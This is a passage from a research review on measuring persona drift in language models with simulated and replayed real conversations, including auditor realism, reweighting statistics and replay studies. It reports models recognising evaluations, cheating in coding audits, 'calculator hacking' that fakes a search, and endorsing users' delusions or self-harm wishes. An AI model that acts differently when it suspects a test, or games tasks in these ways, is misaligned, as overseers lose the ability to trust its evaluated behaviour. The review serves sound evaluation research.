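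Few teams have so many sessions of this kind. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) instead models how psychological factors influence one another in a person, and rewards the simulator when its conversations reflect those relationships. In an interactive study, 30 mental-health professionals and trainees gave this simulator the highest average rating for authenticity. This is encouraging, but agreement with real failure rates would be stronger evidence because, as noted earlier, clinicians may have talk therapy in mind rather than chats with a machine.

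### Real system prompts, tools and code

An automated auditor may also invent the system prompt, tools and files, and these can reveal that a session is a test even when the user is convincing. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. They ran 50 audits, ten for each of five coding scenarios that might lead the target to cheat. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Codebases less closely related to the task worked only slightly worse. With the library, the judge flagged transcripts as too clean much less often, but it flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

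The target model's rate of cheating did not change significantly. This model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have still recognised the audit, since the judge identified it in two thirds of comparisons. The experiment was also small, with 50 audits per condition, so the margin of error for the difference between two rates can be as large as 20 percentage points.

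In a scenario with much higher stakes, the library made almost no difference, and the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario's instructions in a more detailed and plausible way raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version brought it to 19.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the scenario. (These comparisons used a more varied set of real transcripts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those for the coding scenarios.)

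Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the target model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, while the auditor still wrote the user's messages and the tool results. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only one to three percentage points for four other models. The targets were no less likely to say that they were being tested.

These methods suit coding agents better than ordinary chats. A drift test with a chatbot may have no tools or files, and Lu and colleagues didn't even use a system prompt. The nearest equivalents for a chat would be the product's actual system prompt and real documents for the simulated user to paste in.

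### Drafting and revising every message

Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computation on each of the auditor's actions instead of collecting real material, a method they call critique refinement. The auditor drafts a message or a tool result. A separate copy of the target model reads the draft in context and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and a copy of the target picks the more realistic of the two versions. In the main experiments, the auditor did this twice for each of four drafts. The four winners then competed in a knockout, and only the final winner entered the conversation.

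| Target model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Each target judged its own audits, so the rows can't be compared. The method also optimises the dialogue to suit the model that later judges it, which probably inflates the result. Initial experiments with other judges still showed an improvement.

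Critique refinement uses about as much extra computation as letting the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches. On a subset of 50 scenarios with Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic of those approaches had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement. But the longer search was better at finding misbehaviour. For a researcher who wants to find the worst thing a model will do, more attempts are the better use of computation, at least with current models.

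The main drawback of critique refinement is that audits can drift from their purpose, because a message that looks ordinary often no longer tests anything. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. The cause was GPT-5.5's feedback. About 9% of its critiques kept the purpose of the audit in view, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 wrote the feedback instead, adherence recovered. More rounds of revision improved realism most but also reduced adherence most, while extra drafts without revision barely helped. Among the audits that stayed on subject, win rates still rose for all four targets.

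Critique refinement also changed which behaviours appeared. The conversations became longer, more gradual and less blunt. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misbehaviour had been drastic action in extreme situations, which the more realistic audits no longer produced. The Claude models more often gave in to a sympathetic user who had pushed back just once. Changing the situations in this way could also raise or lower a drift estimate, even if the target's response to any given message stayed the same.

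### Choosing a remedy

Researchers should work on the scenario and the overall course of the conversation before the wording of the messages. Better messages didn't make the sycophancy audits more convincing as a whole, and in the high-stakes scenario a more plausible situation helped more than real prompts and tools. For a drift test, a researcher could take the outline of a real session from the reference corpus, including its changes of subject, pasted text and dull stretches, and have the simulator follow it with new content. None of these studies tested this method, but it is aimed at the problem that better wording didn't fix. If the researcher wants to measure drift on an unusual subject, that subject should stay in the test.

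After that, the choice depends on the available data. A company with many logged sessions can use them to train a simulator of its own users. Other researchers can give a chat model profiles with examples, or use UserLM if the dialogues are short. Critique refinement needs no logs, but someone has to check that the conversations still test what they were meant to test.

A gain on one measure can come with a loss on another. Kantharuban and Mueller tested a customer simulator without a persona and with personas supplied in several ways. PPol uses prompts that a program has evolved to make users realistic and varied. CUE, their own method, learns a numerical summary of how a person behaved in a session and turns it into written instructions, with examples from similar sessions. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulator. Lower is better in every column.

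| Persona method | How easily a judge spots the simulated user | Error in the agent's success rate | Error in the share of failures caused by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| PPol | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| RealUserSim | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| CUE | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

PPol and RealUserSim made the simulated customers harder to tell from real ones but moved the agent's results further from those with people. CUE improved both measures here, but with a small Llama model as the simulator, CUE's success rates were less accurate than those without a persona. All three methods would have passed a test based only on the judge's verdict.

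It is best to change one thing at a time and repeat all the measurements after each change: the distances from the reference corpus, the judges' comparisons at early and late turns, and the check that the dialogues are still about their assigned subjects. If the drift estimate also changes, the researcher can replay the old and new user messages that came just before the target left its usual character. This shows whether the new users are saying the same things more naturally or saying different things.

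## Calculating what a mismatch does to a drift estimate

Even the best simulators differ from real users, so a researcher has to work out how much those differences could change the drift estimate. The experiment by Lu and colleagues is useful here because it shows which parts of a conversation drift depends on.

### The Assistant Axis experiment

Lu and colleagues measured drift from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it writes. They had each target model answer the same questions both as itself and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for answers in character from the average for ordinary answers. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Replies in the model's usual character lie towards one end of this axis, and persona drift is movement away from that end.

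Three target models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each had 100 conversations per scenario with each of three simulators (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). In coding and writing, the replies moved only slightly and mostly stayed in the assistant's usual range. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with every target and simulator, though Llama drifted most in philosophy. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, probably because simulated users asked it for particular creative voices.

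A drifted reply isn't necessarily harmful. In a separate test, models answered as a character before receiving a harmful request. They complied more often when their first reply was further from the assistant end, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant end, but the models complied more often as the demon.

### Why the estimate depends on the user's wording

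In a regression, the meaning of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation (R-squared) in a reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply.

The low figure may seem to show that a message hardly moves the model, but it is about what one would expect if the model's position depended on the latest message alone. The change between two replies then depends on two messages, and the regression uses only one of them. Let R² be the share of variation in position that the latest message predicts, and let ρ be the correlation between the effects of consecutive messages. If everything else is random noise, the message should predict a share of

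R²(1 − ρ)² / (2(1 − ρR²))

of the variation in the change. With R² = 0.65 and ρ = 0.55, this is 0.10. Both results are therefore compatible with a model that starts afresh at every reply.

The regression results don't prove that user messages cause drift, because users respond to what the model has just said, and their messages therefore partly reflect earlier drift. The regression also seems to pool all four scenarios. Distinguishing coding questions from philosophical ones would be enough to predict a good part of the variation, so the R-squared within a single scenario could be much lower.

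Still, if position depends mainly on the latest message, a drift estimate is largely an average over the messages the simulator writes. Drifted replies tended to follow four kinds of message: pressing the model to reflect on its own workings, demanding to know what its experience is like, asking for a particular authorial voice, and confiding something painful. Suppose a model drifts after 60% of painful disclosures and 5% of practical questions. With a simulator that writes nine disclosures for every practical question, the measured drift rate will be 54.5%. With people who write equal numbers of each, the same model's rate would be 32.5%, even though both sets of conversations would be put in the same category.

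The simulator's instructions could shift the mix in either direction. One persona is a media artist who treats chats with a model as collaborative world-building. But the prompt tells the simulator to ask mostly for assistance and to give directives, which should produce more of the practical requests that keep a model in character. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations are probably not fully realistic and recommend repeating the experiment with people.

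### The estimate as a weighted sum

With K types of conversation, the drift estimate is

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K,

where wₖ is the share of conversations that belong to type k and dₖ is the average drift in that type. The numbers below are illustrative. They take drift to be the share of replies outside the assistant's usual range.

| Type | Drift | Share in test | Contribution | Share in deployment | Contribution |
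|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.05 | 25% | 0.0125 | 60% | 0.030 |
| Writing | 0.05 | 25% | 0.0125 | 36% | 0.018 |
| Therapy-like | 0.40 | 25% | 0.100 | 3% | 0.012 |
| Philosophy of AI | 0.50 | 25% | 0.125 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.25 | | 0.065 |

The model behaves identically in both cases, but the estimate is nearly four times as high with equal shares. A researcher can correct this without rerunning the test by reweighting the conversations. Each conversation's weight is its type's share in deployment divided by that type's share in the test, which gives 2.4 for coding, 1.44 for writing, 0.12 for therapy-like conversations and 0.04 for philosophical ones.

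The drift figures depend on a chosen cut-off for what counts as drift, because Lu and colleagues report average positions on the axis, not shares of drifted replies. Their paper sets a threshold for holding a model's activations near the assistant end, but that threshold is close to the average for ordinary assistant replies, so it might count about half of those as drift. A more sensible cut-off would be one that only 5% of replies to ordinary requests fall below. The drift rate of 0.05 in coding and writing would then be just the false-alarm rate. Subtracting it leaves 0.20 in the test and 0.015 in deployment, so the test would exaggerate the excess drift 13-fold.

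After reweighting, coding and writing account for 0.048 of the 0.065 total, so errors in those two figures matter most. If coding drift were really 0.10, the total would rise by 0.03, while the same error in philosophy would change it by 0.0005. Assuming that coding drift is negligible would be risky, since *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions.

### How much precision reweighting costs

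Reweighting makes the result depend on fewer conversations. The usual measure of this is the Kish effective sample size,

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

where wᵢ is now the weight of a single conversation. For 100 conversations of each type, it is

400² / (100 × (2.4² + 1.44² + 0.12² + 0.04²)) ≈ 204.

The 400 conversations are therefore about as informative as 204 equally weighted ones. That ratio of 0.51 is just above the warning level of 0.5 used in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), where the median ratio across the paper's own 120 comparisons was 0.90. *PowerBench* (2026) had a more extreme imbalance: when it weighted 24 models by usage, one model received 40% of the weight, and the effective number of models fell to 5.3. The paper kept that result because the imbalance was real, but also repeated the analysis without the dominant model. A drift test could likewise repeat its analysis without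 any persona or type that dominates.

The Kish formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that drift is equally variable in every type. If the test classifies each conversation as drifted or not, the standard error is

√(Σ wₖ² dₖ(1 − dₖ) / nₖ),

with nₖ conversations of type k. In the example this is 0.015, so the 95% interval around 0.065 runs from about 0.035 to 0.095. Even this is optimistic for a design with five personas per scenario. In the worst case, all conversations with the same persona turn out alike, and the 20 personas have an effective sample size of about ten.

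For a researcher who only wants the deployment average, the most precise division of 400 conversations would be about 228 on coding, 137 on writing, 26 therapy-like and 9 philosophical, with a standard error of 0.011. But the researcher would learn almost nothing about how the model handles philosophy from nine conversations. Sampling each type equally and reweighting the results seems a better compromise, since it loses little precision and still gives a usable estimate for each type.

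### What reweighting cannot repair

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states the two assumptions behind scores of this kind. Every type of conversation that occurs in deployment has to appear in the test, and results within each type have to follow the same pattern in the test as in deployment.

The assumption about coverage fails if, for example, deployment includes role-play and the test has none, because no weight can turn coding conversations into role-play. The researcher can still calculate limits. Let u be the share of deployment that the test leaves out and D_c the drift in the rest. Since drift is between 0 and 1,

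(1 − u)D_c ≤ D ≤ (1 − u)D_c + u.

If 10% of deployment is uncovered and the drift elsewhere is 0.065, the overall figure lies between about 0.06 and 0.16. Adding more conversations of the types already in the test won't narrow this range, because its width is always u, the uncovered share. The range does narrow if we assume that the missing conversations drift no less than coding and no more than philosophy, which lowers the upper limit to 0.11. These limits don't include sampling error.

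The range also depends on whether the researcher averages over conversations or messages. If the missing 10% of conversations are the longest and contain half of all messages, a message-weighted estimate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.53, a range that provides almost no information.

Missing short sessions are easier to correct for than missing long ones. To represent a four-turn session, the researcher can use the first four turns of a 15-turn dialogue, with separate weights for each combination of type and turn. This is imperfect because of the survivorship problem, since a simulator that has to keep talking may write differently from someone who is about to leave. Missing long sessions are harder to correct for because a 15-turn test has no data on later turns, such as turn 200.

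The assumption about results within a type fails whenever simulated users behave differently from real users of the same kind. For evaluations with model judges, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends collecting some trusted labels in each new setting to check that a measure carries over. In a drift test, this would mean checking a small sample of real sessions of each type.

### Which way each mismatch pushes the estimate

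The table gives the likely direction of each error for a general assistant, with a test like the one above.

| Mismatch | Likely effect on the estimate | Can reweighting correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length of 15 turns | too high for typical sessions, too low for the longest | only for shorter sessions |
| One topic per dialogue | unknown overall | no |
| Too much distress and philosophy | too high | between types, not within them |
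| No role-play | too low, if requested characters count as drift | no |
| Cooperative users | unknown | no |
| Evaluation awareness | unknown, perhaps too low | no |

**Length.** The size of the error depends on whether drift keeps growing as the conversation gets longer. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that it levelled off. At every turn, they compared a model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the reference for sticking to the user's goal. The gap fluctuated around a level specific to each model, and reminders of the goal lowered that level.

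This is limited evidence about persona drift. The runs were short, and in the more realistic half of the study the models under test played customers, so the results show how well a simulator sticks to its instructions. The statistical argument for a restoring force is also weaker than it looks. Dongre and colleagues relied on the finding that large gaps tended to shrink at the next turn, but noisy measurements produce the same pattern, since an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one.

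Suppose drift levels off, starting at zero and covering a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.40 at each turn. It will average 0.16 over a four-turn session, 0.30 over 15 turns and nearly 0.40 over a very long session. A 15-turn test would then give almost twice the average drift of a typical four-turn session and understate that of the longest sessions by a quarter. If drift keeps growing instead, the test will understate it by more in long sessions. Drift could also peak and then fall. In five of the six session types in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of older adults' care, the assistant departed from its role or the session plan most often in the later middle of the conversation.

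Changing the topic to a practical question can reverse a model's drift. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical answers until the user asked for several ordinary explanations. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs.

ThoughtTrace participants changed topic in about one in six follow-up messages. If users in distress changed topic as often and never returned to the original subject, 37% of the replies in a 15-turn session would be about that subject. If drift were 0.40 on that subject and 0.05 on others, it would average 0.18 over the session. This average is probably too low, because people in distress presumably stay on the subject longer and come back to it. Applying the correction to philosophy as well would reduce the deployment estimate from 0.065 to about 0.056.

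However, real users also make personal and philosophical remarks in coding and writing sessions, which are 96% of the total in the example. If only 3% of the replies in those sessions followed such remarks and drifted as often as therapy-like replies do, the estimate would go back up to 0.065. The mismatch could therefore raise or lower the overall estimate, although one-topic dialogues probably exaggerate drift in conversations about distress.

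**Emotional content.** Reweighting can correct an excess of emotional conversations only as accurately as the real share is known. In the example, raising the therapy-like share from 3% to 6% and reducing the coding share to match adds about 0.01 to the drift estimate. An excess of crises within therapy-like conversations probably raises the estimate too. For a companion app, the error could be in the opposite direction.

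The effect of leaving out role-play depends on whether playing a character the user requested counts as drift. Measured on the Assistant Axis, it usually would. If role-play made up 5% of deployment and 80% of its replies fell outside the usual range, the drift estimate would rise from 0.065 to 0.10. If drift meant only failing to drop the character when asked, the estimate might not rise at all. Reporting both figures would be best.

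Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers tend to change course quietly after an agent's mistake instead of objecting. This could lower a drift estimate, because complaints that the model is still hedging are one kind of message that leads to drift. It could also raise the estimate, if a cooperative simulator goes along with a drifting model where a person would object or leave. Seshadri and colleagues found that even for task success, the error changed sign with the difficulty of the task.

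A more critical simulator is not necessarily more realistic. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a profile built from a real session can record someone's annoyance with one assistant as a permanent trait. The simulated user then keeps criticising a new assistant that has done nothing wrong.

A simulator's own habits can also cause drift that human users wouldn't cause. In the debates that Ko and Geiping ran, other models picked up Claude Haiku's tendency to comment on the conversation itself. Asking the target to reflect on its own workings is among the strongest triggers of drift, and a simulated user who comments on the conversation comes close to doing that.

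**Evaluation awareness.** If the target recognises a share a of the dialogues as tests, and recognition changes its drift by δ on average, the error in the estimate is a × δ. Both numbers are hard to find. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and version 4.5 only 12.5%, but version 4.6 mentioned being tested less often unprompted (2.3% versus 11.0%). If recognition reduced drift by 0.10, the error for version 4.6 would be −0.002 based on its unprompted mentions and −0.046 based on its answers when asked. An error of −0.046 would be serious for an estimate of 0.065. The true error may lie in between, since asking about testing can prompt a suspicion the model didn't already have.

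The sign of δ is also uncertain, since studies disagree on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that stated awareness of being tested makes Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. More refusals may mean that a model stays closer to its assistant character, so a test would understate drift, but this is a guess.

An experiment could measure δ for open-weight models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed QwQ's activations to lower its rate of evaluation awareness on one set of prompts from 17.7% to 0.8%, or raise it to 57.9%. A researcher could run the same drift test at both settings. Judges should score drift from the text, because changing the activations might itself move the model along the Assistant Axis.

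These errors can also mask one another. The unmodified simulator that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested wrote more turns than real users did. When they cut its sessions short, before users had finished checking the work, the session lengths and the mix of user actions moved closer to the real ones, and the realism scores rose. A drift estimate could likewise be right only because too much distress happened to offset too little role-play, in which case the estimate might be wrong for the next model.

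### Averages, worst cases and rankings

All of this applies to estimates of average drift, which need both the right mix of conversations and realistic behaviour within each type. A search for the worst thing a model might do can tolerate a very unrealistic mix, as long as a real person could plausibly write the simulated user's messages. In one of the case studies by Lu and colleagues, Llama endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. A single transcript like this shows that the failure is possible, however rare such users are.

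A search that finds nothing is much less informative. If 100 independent conversations contain no severe case, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a million such sessions would contain 30,000 severe cases.

Forecasting the worst case is also different from searching for it, because a forecast does need a realistic mix. Let F(τ) be the share of user messages for which the chance of a bad reply is at most τ. The probability that at least one of n independent messages exceeds τ is

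1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimated these chances for 30% of 7,725 harmful requests and reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But both parts were random samples from the same set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extended such forecasts to deployments too large to test, and suggested drawing the test messages from past usage or a small beta test to keep them representative.

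Even large errors can leave a ranking of models unchanged if they are similar for every model, as when a simulator adds 10 percentage points to each model's drift rate. But the wrong mix of conversations can reverse the ranking. Suppose model A drifts in 2% of practical conversations and 50% of emotional ones, and model B in 8% and 20%. If the two kinds are equally common, B drifts less overall (14% versus 26%). If only 4% of conversations are emotional, A drifts less (4% versus 8%). The order changes when one conversation in six is emotional, so a developer only needs to know whether the product's share is above or below that.

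Such reversals happen in practice. On one dataset in *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a money-laundering benchmark, reweighting the results to match the full population changed which model came first. In *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), the best model depended on which collection of personas the simulated users came from.

Large differences between models are more reliable than small ones. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ranked 25 agents by a model judge's scores for conversations with simulated customers. The ranking correlated at 0.94 with the agents' verified success rates, and at 0.93 when a different model played the customers. But among pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 0.1, the worse agent scored higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs whose success rates were far apart.

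A ranking also becomes less accurate if the simulator treats models differently. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to favour particular agents, the ranking moved further from the one based on real users, and none of the three earlier sets of realism measures they tested detected the favouritism. A simulator might favour a model from its own developer without being told to. Lu and colleagues avoided that risk because none of their simulators came from the same company as a target.

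## Checking drift estimates against real sessions

Every correction in the last section starts from drift rates measured with simulated users. Three studies from 2026 instead test models on recordings of real sessions, on a scale large enough to show where such rates might be wrong. The basic technique in all three is to give a model a prefix, meaning a recorded conversation up to some point, and have it write the next reply, so the user's words are real.

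### Long coding sessions

For *ContextEcho*, 29 people donated 57 sessions of up to 2,484 user turns with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Drift is hard to measure in these sessions because a question about the model's character becomes part of the conversation and can change what follows. The researchers therefore copy the session at a set point, ask one question in the copy, score the answer and discard the copy.

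They ask, for example, what the model's favourite programming language is, or whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. A judge model gives 3 points to an answer in the usual assistant manner, such as a statement that the model has no personal preferences, and 0 to an answer that simply names a favourite. The same question also goes to a copy in which meaningless filler, with the same length and turn structure, replaces the session. The drift gap is

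Δ = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session,

so a positive gap means that the content of the session, and not just the amount of text, has moved the model away from its usual manner.

The researchers tested 23 models at up to 12 points in one session of 1,242 user turns. The average gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models that received them.

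A synthetic test looks likely to miss this, since the simulated coding conversations of Lu and colleagues mostly kept models within their usual range. The timing doesn't fit an explanation based on length, because a dialogue of 15 turns would have been long enough to catch most of the gap. In a closer look at the start of the session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after a single message. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by the fifth message, and Sonnet 4.6 went from almost nothing at the fifth to 0.68 at the 25th. Across all 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the target, the gap was present at the first measured point and shrank slightly afterwards.

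The evidence against slow growth is weaker than it looks, though. Most measurements gave the model a fixed window of the session instead of the full history to that point, so they couldn't show the effect of a growing history. In a rerun with complete histories, the gap changed by 0.01 from beginning to end, with a 95% interval of −0.17 to 0.18. The average gap for Sonnet 5 was 0.165, so a change within that interval could roughly double the gap or eliminate it.

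The two studies more likely disagree because they measured different things. Lu and colleagues used the model's activations to score its replies to coding requests. *ContextEcho* scored answers to personal questions, which a simulated programmer with an assigned coding topic never asks. *ContextEcho* also tested the Assistant Axis on Qwen 3 32B, and pushing the activations back towards the assistant end did not bring the judge's scores back up. A model can therefore seem steady in one of these tests and unsteady in the other.

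### What the controls change

In two further controls, the researchers replaced the real session first with a shuffled version of it, then with an unrelated real session. Both shifted the model about as much as the original did, with differences of less than 0.02 points, so the shift isn't caused by the particular history between one programmer and one model.

This is fairly good news for anyone building a synthetic test, because real coding material from almost any source might produce the same effect. "Drift over a conversation" is also a slightly misleading description, since the models may just be copying the style of the text they are given. All 23 models read replies written by Claude, so for a model from another company, part of the gap could be imitation of Claude. Nobody has yet measured how far each model would drift in a long session containing its own replies.

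The size of the gap also depends on the comparison and the judge. Sonnet 5's gap was 0.68 when compared with a fresh chat, over three times its gap when compared with filler in the same analysis. When five judge models scored the answers, their average gaps ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and the combined result from two of them was indistinguishable from zero. The judges agreed much more on which models drift, and all five ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The ranking therefore seems usable, but the average for a model with little drift is too unreliable for a safety report. Newer models don't reliably drift less. In September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

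A session can affect the model even when the gap is near zero. The researchers also asked for a single command with no introduction, and measured the length of the answer without a judge. Opus 4.1 showed no drift on the personal questions, but its answers to this request were typically almost eight times as long after the main session as after filler.

One of their side experiments addresses the earlier question of whether an unrelated request reverses a model's drift. Sonnet 5 averaged 1.54 across ten sessions. After four short inserted user messages asking for a unit conversion, it scored 2.00. A reminder that it was an AI without preferences, and an example of a terse answer, raised the score to 2.91. This supports the suspicion that one-topic dialogues exaggerate how long drift lasts, at least for this model.

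### Replaying conversations with delusional users

Coding sessions contain little of the distress that worries developers most. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages, taken from the Stanford logs of 18 people with delusions. At each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation so far and writes a reply. A judge model checks the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The researchers then discard the reply and continue the conversation with what the original chatbot wrote.

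The main test uses short histories because people had to read each one to remove identifying details. A separate experiment with GPT-5.4 added earlier messages from the same conversation before each history. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the added messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them.

This is close to what a drift test should measure. If only the amount of history changes, the user's latest message can't explain the difference. In simulated conversations, the history and the latest message usually both change between an early turn and a late one. A 15-turn dialogue has only 30 messages, so a synthetic test limited to 15 turns would be little help in predicting what happens after 350 messages.

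More history didn't make everything worse. Moore and colleagues estimated the effect of each extra 100 messages while controlling for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Change per 100 added messages |
|---|---|
| Romantic or friendly attachment to the user | about +6 points |
| Delusional replies, including claims of sentience | about +4 points |
| Discouraging violence or self-harm | about −4 points |
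| Sycophancy | no clear effect |
| Helping with violence or self-harm | no clear effect |

A drift test that scored only sycophancy would have shown no change in GPT-5.4. Averaging all five measures into one score would have combined those that really changed with those that didn't.

The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% may partly come from survivorship, because only messages with at least 350 others before them can count toward the second figure, which excludes short conversations. People who mention suicide deep into a very long conversation may differ from people who mention it near the start, so a fair comparison needs the same messages at both depths. The researchers plotted that comparison for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

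### Why the same model does better the second time

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies in these histories. When Moore and colleagues gave it the same histories again, it behaved much better than it had in the logs.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 62% | 36% | 21% |
| Delusional | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Attached to the user | 67% | 36% | 11% |
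| Helping with harm | 12% | 7% | under 1% |

We should expect much of this gap because of how the researchers chose the histories. They started with the stretches in which a behaviour was most frequent, then kept those that showed it most clearly. Suppose a model shows a behaviour in half of its replies, purely at random, and every stretch contains ten replies. In the 10% of stretches where the behaviour is most frequent, about 77% of the replies will show it. If the same model is run on those stretches again, the rate will fall to 50% even though the model hasn't changed.

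Moore and colleagues suggest another cause. The replay lacks whatever system prompt, saved memories or exact model version the users had, and some of these may have made the original chatbot worse. Rerunning GPT-4o on randomly chosen stretches would separate the two explanations, because it would remove the effect of selection but not the effect of a missing system prompt or memory.

Until someone does that, the rerun is the safer baseline for comparing models. Delusional replies drop by 34 or 35 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 when measured against the rerun, and by 71 points when measured against the original transcripts. Anyone who builds a drift test from the worst sessions in a log will run into the same effect, because those sessions make the problem look more frequent than it was and a new model will seem to have improved more than it did.

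### OpenAI's forecasts before release

Neither of these studies can give a deployment rate, since one uses volunteers' coding sessions and the other uses conversations chosen for harm. Williams and colleagues sampled at random from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, using about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. To forecast how a new model will behave, they cut each conversation with the previous model after a randomly chosen user message, have the new model write one reply, and grade that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations.

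Over 60 pairs of forecasts and results, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation with the published rates was 0.88 on the same scale, and a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not better overall.

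The simulation did better when there was a real change to predict. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. It also predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 cases across the releases, compared with seven of 13 for a test using prompts that had caused trouble before. These results are the better argument for the method, because a developer mostly needs a warning when the next model will differ from the last one.

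The largest error was 21-fold. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers split such errors into two parts by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on its own prefixes) × (rate on its own prefixes / forecast).

The first factor measures how far the test environment differs from the product by comparing real replies with regenerated ones when the conversations come from the same model. The second measures the effect of using the older model's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's,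 and they have since corrected it.

This split is encouraging for drift because conversations recorded with an older model caused less error than one might fear, at least between neighbouring versions from the same company. It also suggests checking the system prompt, tools and sampling settings before spending months on a more realistic simulated user.

### What carries over to persona drift

The OpenAI study measures how often a reply is bad, not how much a model changes during a conversation. But three of its 20 categories resemble behaviours that drift tests measure. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

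| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

All three forecasts were too low, by factors of 3.0, 2.2 and 1.7, and the old model's rate would have been more accurate each time. Three categories are too few to establish a pattern, but emotional reliance might build up between a model and a user over many turns, and a method that regenerates a single reply cannot reproduce that. The researchers report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, though they don't give separate results for these categories.

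The result on evaluation awareness carries over more directly. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Real prefixes thus remove most of the cues a model could use to recognise a test. Removing them does not necessarily change the model's behaviour, since the rate of cheating stayed roughly the same when coding audits were made more realistic. Preparing real conversations can also add cues. In *DelusionEval*, the anonymisation software replaced names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which look odd in an intimate chat.

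To test for drift with this method, a researcher could give the model each user message twice, once with the whole preceding conversation and once alone, and score both replies for character. The average difference in scores is the effect of the history. Plotting that difference against the length of the history would show whether drift grows, and averaging it over a random sample of traffic would estimate drift in deployment. Some messages make no sense alone ("do the second one"), so the version without the full history may need to include the last few turns.

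### Public conversations as a substitute

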